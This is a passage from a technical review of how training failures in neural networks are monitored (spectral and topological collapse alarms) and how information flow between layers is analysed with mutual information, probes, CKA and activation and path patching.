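Kakati then applied three standard change-detection methods to eleven signals that require no labels. Even the best combinations, chosen after seeing the results, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in only 9 of 26 runs. In every affected run, choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe would have selected one at or after the start of the decline. The networks were small and trained on artificial images, so the decline may be rare elsewhere. But the training loss was misleading too, and that is when a second kind of monitor would be most valuable.

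### Why a new threshold does not help

A conventional collapse alarm goes off when the dimension falls below a threshold. In Wang's second experiment, healthy runs ended with a centred RankMe of about 813. Runs with a high learning rate ended lower, between 797 and 810, and runs with repeated examples ended higher, between 878 and 887. A threshold of 811 would separate the high-learning-rate runs from the healthy ones but miss all the runs with repeated examples. To catch those too, the threshold would have to be above 887, and then every healthy run would set off the alarm.

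A single threshold cannot separate the readings of healthy networks from those of damaged networks when one kind of damage raises the dimension and another lowers it, so the monitor has to test for both increases and decreases.

### A monitor for both directions

Wang designed the second experiment so that the damage began at a known moment and no run helped to set the thresholds by which it was judged. It worked as follows:

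1. For each of three seeds, train the model normally for 300 steps and save it.
2. Continue from the saved model in four separate branches of 600 steps. One stays healthy, one uses the high learning rate, one repeats eight examples, and one trains on school mathematics at eight times the standard learning rate.
3. Every 10 steps, measure centred RankMe, covariance effective rank, the 95% count, the average similarity between tokens and a fifth quantity, which is zero when all eigenvalues are equal and grows as they become unequal.
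4. Set one seed aside. Use only the healthy branches of the other two to calculate each measure's normal average and spread, and to set its alarm threshold.
5. Test the branches of the seed that was set aside, then repeat the procedure with each of the other seeds set aside in turn.

The monitor uses a cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The test adds up small deviations, so a persistent change can trigger an alarm even if no single reading is extreme. To detect increases, it keeps a running total that starts at zero. At each measurement, it subtracts the normal average from the reading, divides by the normal spread, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the test resets it to zero.

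Suppose four readings are 1.5, 2, −0.2 and 3 spreads from the average. The total becomes 1, 2.5, 1.8 and 4.3, so a threshold of 4 would trigger an alarm at the fourth reading. A second total tracks decreases in the same way, with the signs reversed. With five measures and two directions, the monitor keeps ten totals and stops at the first alarm.

The spectral monitor detected all nine damaged branches within 10 to 60 steps. Wang also set a simple alarm to go off when the held-out loss rose above its healthy average by more than three times its normal spread. This alarm took 10 to 30 steps. The spectral monitor was earlier in one branch, by a single measurement, tied in two, and later in the other six, by up to 50 steps. Wang averaged the loss over about 31,000 tokens, so it varied very little between healthy runs and even a small increase stood out.

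The spectral alarms still came before serious damage. In the mathematics branches, the monitor went off 20 to 60 steps after the change, while the loss took 190 to 220 steps to exceed that of a healthy branch by 0.3. But running text through the model produces both the representations and the loss, so a developer who has one can usually get the other.

### False alarms on healthy runs

The healthy branches also set off the monitor, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, partly because of the gap between healthy seeds mentioned earlier. One seed had a centred RankMe of 814.2 when the branches split, the other two had about 813.0, and readings within a run varied by only about 0.5. The cumulative-sum test treats this fixed gap as a change. The gap is 2.4 times the variation within a run and adds 1.9 to the total at each measurement, so the total would cross a threshold of 12, the low end of the range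 that Wang reports, after about seven measurements.

After seeing these results, Wang tried subtracting each run's starting value from its later readings. This removed one false alarm, but the other two healthy branches still set off the monitor after 140 and 240 steps. Damage still set it off within 60 steps. In these runs, checking only the first 100 steps after each change in training would have caught all the damage without a false alarm. Three seeds are too few to show that this would work in general, and the correction needs to be tested on new runs.

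Using ten tests together makes calibration harder. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% without assuming that the tests are independent, a developer would have to hold each test's false-alarm rate below 0.5%. Two healthy runs are too few to check this, because the measured rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A more practical approach would be to fix all the thresholds and treat the ten tests as one monitor. If that monitor then raised no false alarms on 59 new healthy runs, the developer could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on such runs was below 5%. At the speeds Wang reports, the 59 runs would take less than a day on one graphics card for a model of this size, but a large model would need far more computation.

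*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a much larger test of monitors for failing training runs, with 100 failed and 200 healthy runs. Its thresholds allow one false alarm for every five healthy runs, and one of the reported false-alarm rates, 20.5%, is close to that target. But if runs had been stopped at those alarms, healthy runs would have lost an average of 17% of their training budget. A monitor with a well-calibrated threshold can therefore still cut off too much healthy training to be used for stopping runs automatically.

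Wang's evidence is also limited because it comes from a workshop paper on one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and the claim that rank can rise with damage is based on one kind of training. Studies by Li and colleagues and by Kakati make it less likely that the rise is peculiar to that model, but neither tested the two-directional monitor.

### The Collapse Index

Kalinowski (2026), in *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, proposed an alarm based on the shape of the cloud of representations instead of its spectrum. The method links nearby points into a mesh and tracks the mesh's separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces. After each epoch, it updates only the areas around the points that moved most. The Collapse Index is a weighted sum of several changes in the mesh:

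- fragility (40%), which is high when typical loops lie close to areas that have just changed
- churn (30%), the rate of change in the parts that remain after the method simplifies the mesh
- footprint (15%), the share of the underlying calculation that the update affects
- losses of separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces (5% each)

Kalinowski chose these weights by intuition, then tested the index while fine-tuning three small language models to rate the similarity of two sentences. On average, the index reacted about 1.4 epochs earlier than IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance spreads across directions. For two of the models, it also appeared to signal a fall in performance about four to five epochs in advance.

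Those warning times are weak evidence, because Kalinowski calculated them by comparing the index with later performance at several delays and choosing the delay with the best match. This procedure gives a positive warning time even if the index is unrelated to performance. For the third model, bert-base, the average warning time was about three epochs, but the correlations had the wrong sign (0.31 to 0.59), so a higher index tended to precede better performance. In a separate test of models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, the index was ahead of IsoScore in only 30% of experiments and roughly level with it in 40%.

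Comparison with random alarms would show how much warning arises by chance. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) uses this comparison for alarms meant to go off before a language model's answer breaks down. Kalinowski did not include such a baseline, set an alarm threshold or report a false-alarm rate. The Collapse Index might perform better than Wang's monitor, but it has not been tested in a comparable way.

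### Identifying the kind of failure

The best argument for spectral monitoring is that it can help distinguish failures that all raise the held-out loss. Wang's first experiment suggested that repeated examples would raise centred RankMe and that a high learning rate would lower it, and the branched runs confirmed both predictions. With repeated examples, the alarm for increases went off in all three branches and the alarm for decreases never did. With the high learning rate, the alarm for decreases went off first every time.

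The direction of the alarm could help a developer decide whether to search the training data for duplicates or reduce the learning rate. It was less useful for the mathematics branches. In two of them, centred RankMe first set off the alarm for decreases, as it did with a high learning rate. In the third, it set off only the alarm for increases, as it did with repeated examples, but much later.

Measuring the loss on a second kind of text would resolve much of this ambiguity. The mathematics branches ended with a loss of about 1.10 on unseen mathematics problems, compared with 1.38 in healthy branches and at least 2.2 in the other damaged ones. With both losses, a monitor could identify the model that had specialised in mathematics, and the spectrum could help it distinguish the effects of repeated data from those of a high learning rate.

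The false alarms also limit this use. An increase in centred RankMe set off the monitor on the healthy branch after 60 steps, which might have led a developer to look for duplicates that weren't there. A stronger test would use new kinds of damage, hide their causes, and check whether losses and spectral measures together identify those causes more often than losses alone.

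## What can statistics say about information passing between layers?

Measures of dimension describe one layer at a time. To study how information passes through a network, researchers compare a layer with something else, such as the input, the correct answer or another layer. They can compute most of these comparisons from recorded activations without changing the network, which is convenient but limits what they can conclude about cause and effect.

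### Mutual information along a chain of layers

The entropy of a variable is the average number of bits it takes to identify its value. An input drawn from eight equally likely possibilities has an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions identify it. The mutual information between the input X and a layer's activations T is

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X) is the entropy of the input and H(X|T) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the activations. If a layer gives the eight inputs the same activations in pairs, one bit remains, so the layer carries 2 bits about the input. Any reversible change to the activations, such as doubling them, leaves the mutual information as it was. Rescaling a unit therefore can't alter it, which is an advantage over the measures of dimension.

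If each layer receives only the previous layer's output, information about the input can only stay the same or fall with depth. This rule is called the data-processing inequality, and it also applies to information about the correct answer. Later layers can still make the answer easier to read.

In a transformer, the inequality still holds for the complete residual stream, taken over all tokens, because that stream depends only on the complete stream one layer earlier, but it doesn't hold for parts of the stream. For example, the vector that layer 12 adds may contain information about whether a text is in French even if the vector that layer 5 adds contains none, because the skip connection carries that information past layer 5. A single token's representation can also gain information with depth, since attention brings it in from other tokens.

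### The information-plane dispute

In 2017, a theory based on mutual information seemed to explain why large networks do well on new data. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) plotted each layer on a graph called the information plane, with the layer's information about the input, I(X;T), on one axis and its information about the correct label, I(T;Y), on the other. According to the information bottleneck, an older theory that Tishby helped to develop, the best representation T minimises I(X;T) − βI(T;Y). This means discarding as much information about the input as possible while keeping what helps to predict the label, and β sets the balance between the two.

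Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used tiny networks, with 4,096 possible inputs, two labels and layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. The units applied the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated all values in the same bin as identical. In 50 networks with different random starting weights, the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands of passes.

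Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples. They also believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, although they wanted the result verified on larger problems. But in one of their own experiments, where networks were trained on only 5% of the inputs, compression also removed information about the label, much as overfitting would.

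The estimate turned out to depend heavily on the bins. If eight equally likely inputs give a unit the values 0 to 7, the unit identifies the input exactly and carries 3 bits. With bins of width 2, the values 0 and 1 share a bin, as do 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7, so the estimate is 2 bits. If we double the unit's output and halve the weight the next layer applies to it, the network computes the same function, but the values now run from 0 to 14 in steps of 2. Each value falls into its own bin, and the estimate rises to 3 bits. Halving the output and doubling the weight would instead lower the estimate to 1 bit. The binned estimate can therefore differ between networks that compute the same function, which a health indicator should not do.

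The output of a tanh unit always stays between -1 and 1, but training can still push its values into the same bin. If a unit's weighted sums are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, tanh turns them into 0.20, 0.29 and 0.38, which fall into three of the 30 bins. If the weights grow tenfold, the sums become 2, 3 and 4, and tanh gives 0.964, 0.995 and 0.999, which are still different but all fall into the top bin.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that compression depended mainly on the activation function. It occurred with functions that flatten out at both ends, such as tanh, but not with ReLU. In an updated version of the paper (2019), they report that compression also occurred when they computed every weight change from the full training set, which removed the randomness that was supposed to cause it. When only part of the input mattered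 for the task, the networks discarded information about the irrelevant part while fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the rise and fall in the earlier experiments' graphs came from the bins used to estimate mutual information. In a tanh network without internal randomness, different inputs almost always produce different activations. The true mutual information between input and layer therefore equals the entropy of the input throughout training. That entropy is 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely inputs, and infinite if the inputs vary continuously. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimated curves approached 12 bits.

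Adding a little random noise to every hidden unit makes nearby values hard to tell apart, so that training can change the mutual information. A network that classified handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with a noise level of 0.1. In the noisy tanh network, mutual information fell when inputs of the same class moved into tight clusters, and the binned estimate followed the same trend. The original experiments had therefore detected a real change, but it was clustering rather than a loss of information. The noise level also affects the result, as the bin width does. With enough noise, the clusters can tighten with hardly any fall in mutual information.

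One comparison from the same study counts against the idea that compression helps networks to generalise. When Goldfeld and colleagues trained the network with a penalty that kept most of its units away from the flat ends of tanh, compression almost disappeared and test accuracy was 98%. Without the penalty, the network compressed and reached 97%, and its test loss rose late in training while two of its layers were still compressing. This shows that a network can generalise well with almost no compression, but it doesn't prove that compression is harmful, because the penalty may have helped in other ways.

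Binning fails even as a measure of clustering in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit for the digit network, and the estimate still stayed near its maximum in every layer throughout training. A layer of 128 units with two bins each has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so almost no two of the 10,000 images shared a combination. They had to look at single units or at distances between images to see the clusters form.

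Later work has not re-established the original claim. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a digit classifier, using a variational approximation instead of bins. But the estimates then depend on how well the approximation fits at each stage of training, so this is weak support. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, concludes that the relation between compression and generalisation is not simple.

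The same difficulty probably affects language models. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) cites recent work arguing that these models' hidden states almost surely determine the text that produced them. If that is right, an exact measurement of information about the prompt would give the same value at every layer, in both healthy and failing models.

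### What a sample can guarantee

Even where mutual information can change, it is hard to estimate from data. McAllester and Stratos proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020) that if a lower bound estimated from N samples holds with high confidence for every distribution, it can't grow faster than about the logarithm of N.

A sample can't distinguish a very large number of possible values from an even larger one. Suppose a layer identifies every input exactly, and a researcher draws 1,000 inputs that all turn out to be different. If they came from a list of 10 million equally likely inputs, 95% of such samples would contain no repeats, and the mutual information would be 23.3 bits. A method that reported at least 40 bits whenever it found no repeats would nearly always be wrong about lists of this length. A lower bound that is right 95% of the time therefore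 can't usually exceed about 23 bits, even if the true value is infinite. Doubling the sample allows for a list four times as long, which adds only two bits, so guaranteeing 100 bits would take more than 300 trillion samples.

Some popular estimators have an upper limit. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026) note in *DIPHINE* that InfoNCE estimates level off at log N. InfoNCE scores how well a trained model picks an example's true partner out of N candidates, so with 1,024 candidates the estimate can't exceed 10 bits.

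Methods that make assumptions about the data can go beyond the limit. Because Goldfeld and colleagues knew exactly what noise they had added, they could prove an error bound for their estimator. But the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of units. Guaranteeing an error of about 1.2 bits in their small tanh network required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples didn't change the results.

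### What a limited reader can extract

Mutual information measures everything that could be extracted from a layer with unlimited computation, but the next layer can perform only a simple computation. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu, Zhao and colleagues proposed measuring only the information that a chosen class of models can extract. This usable information is the lowest average loss that these models can reach without the representation, minus the lowest they can reach with it. For example, if the lowest average loss is 1 bit without the layer and the best linear classifier reduces it to 0.3 bits using the layer, the layer has 0.7 bits of usable information for linear classifiers.

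Suppose two units are each on or off at random, and the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is on. Together the units determine the answer, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. A linear classifier can't use any of that information, because it can't bring its loss below 1 bit. If the next layer has a unit that is active exactly when the answer is "yes", a linear classifier can use the full bit. Usable information can therefore rise with depth although mutual information can't, which fits the common description of later layers as extracting an answer from earlier ones.

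Probes, like those that Cheng and colleagues trained on layers around the dimension peak, estimate the information that one kind of model can use, and different kinds can give very different results. Nuriyev and Kulp studied gpt-oss-20b, a model in which each layer sends every token to 4 of 32 subnetworks called experts. A small network that considered one token at a time identified 63.1% of the tokens from the choices of experts alone, while a transformer that read the choices for 32 tokens together identified 91.2%. The transformer had more context as well as more capacity, so the gap doesn't come from capacity alone. Still, using only the first probe would have greatly underestimated how much the choices reveal.

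The opposite risk is that a powerful probe learns the task itself instead of reading the answer from the layer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang therefore also trained probes to predict labels they had randomly assigned to words. A probe that predicts these labels almost as well as the real ones may just be memorising words.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise patterns such as ABBA in "cat dog dog cat". To guard against memorisation, they tested the probes on sequences of other words, such as "oil pig pig oil". The probes transferred best in the middle layers, where the words were harder to recover. Intrinsic dimension was also lower in these layers, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found a peak there. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues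 sampled successive steps of solutions to maths problems instead of separate passages.

Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the network uses the information it detects. The probe learns its own weights, and the next layer may not use the direction that the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed that models encode grammatical properties that are useless for their training task. Much of this information came from the models' initial word embeddings. Testing whether a network relies on this information requires an intervention such as ablation.

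### Direction and shared sources

Mutual information has no direction, because A tells as much about B as B tells about A. Transfer entropy, which Schreiber introduced in 2000, adds a direction by using time. The transfer entropy from A to B is

I(Aₜ ; Bₜ₊₁ | Bₜ),

which is how much A's present value helps to predict B's next value for someone who already knows B's present value. If A is a series of coin flips and B copies each flip one step later, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from A to B and zero from B to A.

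Transfer entropy can be computed with depth in place of time, but it is then trivial for whole layers. The complete residual stream at one layer determines the stream at the next, so no other layer can improve the prediction, and the transfer entropy from any other layer is zero.

Transfer entropy can be positive between single units or attention heads, but a shared source can make it positive even when neither affects the other. Suppose C is a series of coin flips, A copies C one step later and B copies C two steps later. A never affects B, but A's present value perfectly predicts B's next value, and the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit. Shared sources are normal in a transformer because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream.

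Estimates of mutual information between layers have the same weakness. Nuriyev and Kulp found that the expert choices in layers 1 to 7 shared a lot of information, while those around layer 11 shared less with earlier or later layers. The early layers might share information because they influence each other, or because they all respond to the same token. Nuriyev and Kulp use these estimates mainly for qualitative comparison.

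### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues point out that transfer entropy also combines different kinds of dependence in a single number. Partial information decomposition separates them. It divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts:

- redundant information, which either source supplies alone
- information unique to the first source
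- information unique to the second source
- synergistic information, which is available only from both together

The example of two units where the answer is "yes" only if exactly one is on shows pure synergy. Knowing the state of one unit gives no information about the answer, but knowing both determines it.

Researchers can measure how much information each source gives about a target and how much both give together. These three numbers don't determine the four parts of that information (one redundant, one unique to each source and one synergistic), so researchers need an extra rule, and the results depend on which rule they choose. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the information from the less informative source. Suppose the target is a pair of independent coin flips, and each source shows one of them. This rule gives one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique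 information, although most people would say that each source supplies one unique bit.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, applied the decomposition to two versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. At each of the 32 layers, they averaged the representations of the image tokens and those of the question tokens separately, then estimated how much information the two averages carried about the answer. The information unique to the image tokens was highest in the first layers and then declined. The information unique to the question tokens rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total at the last layer.

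Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into the language part of the network. Information there can therefore count as "language-unique" in their study even if it came from the image. However, their method discards weak directions, transforms the rest and treats the result as normally distributed. The late rise may only mean that the answer becomes easier for such a method to read in later layers, as with the linear reader.

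The size of the numbers is also a problem. The totals at the last layer range from about 14 to 32 bits, but a million equally likely answers have an entropy of only about 20 bits. The main text describes the target as a discrete answer, while an appendix defines it as the model's numerical score for the correct answer. A continuous score can give totals this high, but then it is unclear what the bits mean.

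The published values don't fit the stated formula either. Wu and colleagues use the rule that sets redundancy equal to the information from the less informative source, which leaves that source with no unique information. Yet in five of the six tasks, the values for the older LLaVA model show unique information from both sources. Synergy is below 2% according to the abstract, but the values for this model's last layer work out at between 2.5% and 11%, depending on the task.

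Wu and colleagues call their quantities "operational proxies" and advise caution about absolute numbers of bits. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it was nearly the same in both models and held when they changed how they averaged the tokens. This consistency doesn't prove that the four parts are what their names suggest. When they blocked attention from the image to the question, all three predicted changes occurred in only two of the six tasks.

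Zhang and colleagues used a more elaborate, 16-part decomposition that follows two sources over time. They compared attention heads in pairs while language models solved maths problems. Their "composition" score measures information that the two heads carry only in combination, both at one step and at the next. Their "preservation" score measures information that the heads share at both steps. In Qwen3-8B, the heads with the most composition relative to preservation were concentrated in the middle layers.

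These scores are a weak basis for conclusions about flow between layers. They are calculated across successive generated tokens, so they describe how the heads change as the model writes, not how one layer affects the next. Zhang and colleagues also reduced each head's output to a single number, its length, and took their data from ten questions. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues prove that the composition score is the hardest of the 16 parts to estimate. It is what remains after subtracting the other 15 from the total, so errors in those parts carry over into it. Still, removing heads with high composition scores reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, so the score seems to identify important heads, whether or not it measures synergy.

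### Similar layers

Another group of measures compares the geometry of two layers. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). To compute linear CKA, a researcher records both layers' activations on the same inputs and subtracts each layer's average. The researcher then makes a table for each layer of the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It is 1 if one layer's activations are a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other's, and 0 if the two sets of activations have no linear relationship.

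Two layers can be similar even if no information has passed between them. For example, two networks trained separately on the same photographs can have similar layers. A layer can also keep all the information from the previous layer and still have low similarity to it. Suppose one layer represents eight inputs as the values 0 to 7 of a single unit, and the next layer has eight units, each active for exactly one input. The second layer keeps all 3 bits of information about the input, but the CKA between the two layers is only 0.38.

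CKA can also miss changes that matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted the weakest axes of variation from a layer and measured how well a classifier could use what was left. The CKA score between the original and reduced layers hardly changed until they had deleted most of the axes. Orthogonal Procrustes, an older measure that rotates one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance, did better overall.

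This insensitivity follows from the formula. If a researcher deletes some of a layer's axes and compares the result with the original, linear CKA equals the square root of the remaining eigenvalues' share of the sum of squared eigenvalues. In the five-unit layer with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, deleting the four smaller axes removes half the variance, but CKA is still 0.89. If the largest eigenvalue were 1,000 instead of 4, CKA would be 0.999998. Two layers of a language model that share the same massive activation could therefore score almost 1 regardless of their other directions.

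Small samples distort CKA too. With few inputs and many units, the dot product of each input with itself dominates both tables, so even unrelated layers can look alike. These dot products also bias the participation ratio.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues later showed, in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), that they could also change CKA values considerably with little effect on what the networks did, so a drop in CKA need not indicate damage. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with six tests, compared more than 20 similarity measures on networks for images, text and graphs, and none was best throughout. A developer following a layer through training would do better to choose a measure shown to react to the kind of damage in question.

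## What do interventions show about the paths information takes?

Interventions can show whether a network uses the information a probe finds in it, and which path that information takes to the output. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) gives a simple example. Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a language model should predict "Apple" as the next token. It makes this prediction from the representation of the last token, "by", so information about Beats Music has to reach that token.

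### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. The second prompt could be "Nest Labs is owned by", for which the answer is "Google". The two names must split into the same number of tokens so that the positions match. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the Beats prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the Nest prompt and record the output.
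3. Run the Nest prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the last subject token's representation at layer 10, with the saved one from the Beats run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Google" towards "Apple".

Researchers often measure this with logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If D is the logit of "Apple" minus the logit of "Google", the normalised effect is

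(D after patching − D in the Nest run) / (D in the Beats run − D in the Nest run).

Suppose D is 4 in the Beats run, −2 in the Nest run and 1 after patching. The effect is then 3/6, so patching this activation restores half of the difference. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, except that they set negative values to zero, which hides any activation that pushes the output the wrong way.

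Repeating this at every layer shows when the information moves. In the early layers, patching the subject restores the answer because the information has not yet moved to other tokens. In the last layers, only patching the final token restores it. If patching either token alone has little effect at some layer, the information is partly in transit or spread over several tokens.

A high score doesn't show that the model stores the fact at that point. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that they could change a fact by editing weights outside the places this kind of tracing identifies.

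### Blocking attention

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so Geva and colleagues blocked it between chosen positions. Each token attends to itself and the tokens before it, with weights that add up to 1. Setting a connection's score to minus infinity before the model computes these weights makes its weight zero. Because the remaining weights must still add up to 1, the intervention also makes the token attend more to everything else. For example, if "by" gives a weight of 0.5 to the subject, 0.3 to "is owned" and 0.2 to itself, blocking the subject raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

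The effect is the relative change in the probability of the right answer. For example, a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 counts as −60%. This scale is less sensitive than the logit difference when the model is very confident. If "Apple" and "Google" were the only candidates, a fall in the probability of "Apple" from 99.9% to 99% would count as a change of less than 1%, although the logit difference would fall by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6.

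Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 facts each. They blocked attention across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information can bypass a single blocked layer by moving at an earlier one. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the last token therefore seems to receive information from "is owned" first and information about Beats Music later.

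To find out where the subject's information came from, Geva and colleagues passed its representation directly to the model's output step, a technique known as the logit lens. In GPT-2's upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens were related to the subject. Removing the output of ten early feed-forward layers at the last subject token cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention's output cut it by less than 30%. For 68% of the prompts, attention in at least one layer then added a vector to the prompt's last token that favored the final answer over all other tokens. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this figure to 30%.

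In this account, the early feed-forward layers collect facts about Beats Music at the last token of its name, and attention later extracts "Apple". *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a different pattern in models based on Qwen, where early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. Geva and colleagues studied only facts that the models recalled correctly, so their results don't show which step fails when a model gets a fact wrong.

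### Path patching

Patching an activation changes everything that depends on it. Path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used in *Interpretability in the Wild*, isolates the direct connection between two parts. To test whether an attention head in layer 30 relies on what layer 5 adds at the subject, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Run the Beats prompt with layer 5's output at the subject replaced by the one from the Nest run. Hold every other component before layer 30 at its value from the normal Beats run, and record the input that reaches the head.
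2. Run the Beats prompt normally, but give that head the recorded input, and let all later layers respond.
3. Divide the resulting fall in D by the difference in D between the normal Beats and Nest runs.

With the values above, a fall from 4 to 2.5 gives a score of 1.5/6, so a quarter of the difference depends on this path. If layer 5 influences the head only through layer 12, the score is zero, because the procedure holds layer 12 fixed.

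### Gradients and graphs

Full patching takes one run for every position and layer, or 640 runs for a 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change that patching would make to each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

Attribution patching is accurate only if the output changes in proportion to the activation. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit is −1 in the normal run and 3 in the other. Patching raises the unit's output from 0 to 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Averaging the gradient over many steps between the two values corrects the error. The gradient is 1 for three quarters of the way, so its average is 0.75, and multiplying this by the input change of 4 gives the true change of 3. Kramár, Lieberum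 and colleagues (2024), who proposed a corrected method called AtP*, found that attention causes a similar problem. When nearly all of a head's attention is already on one token, the gradient is almost zero even if patching would redirect its attention completely.

Gradient approximations to patching can find mostly the right components in a model and still explain its behaviour poorly. Syed, Rager and Conmy reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that gradients recovered known circuits better than a slower method that patches connections one by one. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared single gradients with averaged gradients by keeping only the connections each method selected and checking whether the model still behaved the same. Averaged gradients preserved the behaviour better, although both methods selected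 many of the components that earlier interventions had identified.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid patching by measuring how close each vector is to the sum it contributes to. In the example from the first section, the residual stream (1, 4) and a layer's output (2, −1) add up to (3, 3). The residual stream differs from the sum by 3 in total, and the layer's output by 5. Subtracting each difference from 6, the total size of the sum's coordinates, gives scores of 3 and 1, or shares of 75% and 25%. The method follows the largest shares backwards from the output and needs only one run of the model. The shares don't show whether later layers use what each vector adds.

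Attribution graphs show connections between features rather than between whole layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's feed-forward layers with a trained substitute in which only a few features are active at once. They also held the attention weights fixed, which makes the effect of one feature on another simple to calculate. Their best substitute chose the same next token as the original model only about half the time, so they added correction terms for each prompt and checked important connections by intervening in the original model. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph for the Beats prompt could show "Apple" reaching the last token, but not why attention selected the subject.

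### Whether later layers use earlier ones

A deep model could use its layers to build each result on the one before. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured the size of the change in each later layer's contribution to the residual stream, as a fraction of that contribution's normal length. For example, if a layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 3) after the skip, the change is 1/5, or 20%. They used the largest change over all tokens and prompts, because some layers may matter only for rare computations.

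Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a model strongly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, though it changed the model's prediction about as much. When they skipped a layer only for earlier tokens, most layers in the second half made almost no difference to later tokens. They conclude that these layers mainly adjust the prediction for the current token and don't produce results for later computations to use.

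They also found no sign that models use more depth on harder problems. Neither the difficulty of mathematics problems nor the number of steps in factual questions changed the average depth of the influential layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, likewise found that the share of layers in effective use stayed roughly constant across model sizes and difficulty levels, and did not rise in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models of protein sequences, except that the models that don't generate sequences one item at a time also have a region of weak influence in their early layers.

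Curth and colleagues suspected that averaging over many tokens had obscured differences between tasks. They gave models short stories about family relations that required 2 to 10 steps of reasoning and ended just before a one-token answer, such as "grandson". In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy measured with the logit lens rose several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Smaller models showed little difference. In patching experiments on longer stories, information about a relation generally reached later tokens at an earlier layer. Curth and colleagues call this evidence limited, and one of their patching results, that information reached the last token earlier, did not recur in stories with more varied relations.

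These findings are partly compatible, since a model can use its second half mostly for small adjustments and still need a few more layers for a hard question. The skipping measure depends on the length of a change, so it can underrate a small change that later layers rely on. It can also overstate dependence, because it counts any response to the missing layer, even if the later layer is only compensating for the damage.

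### A shared space for words

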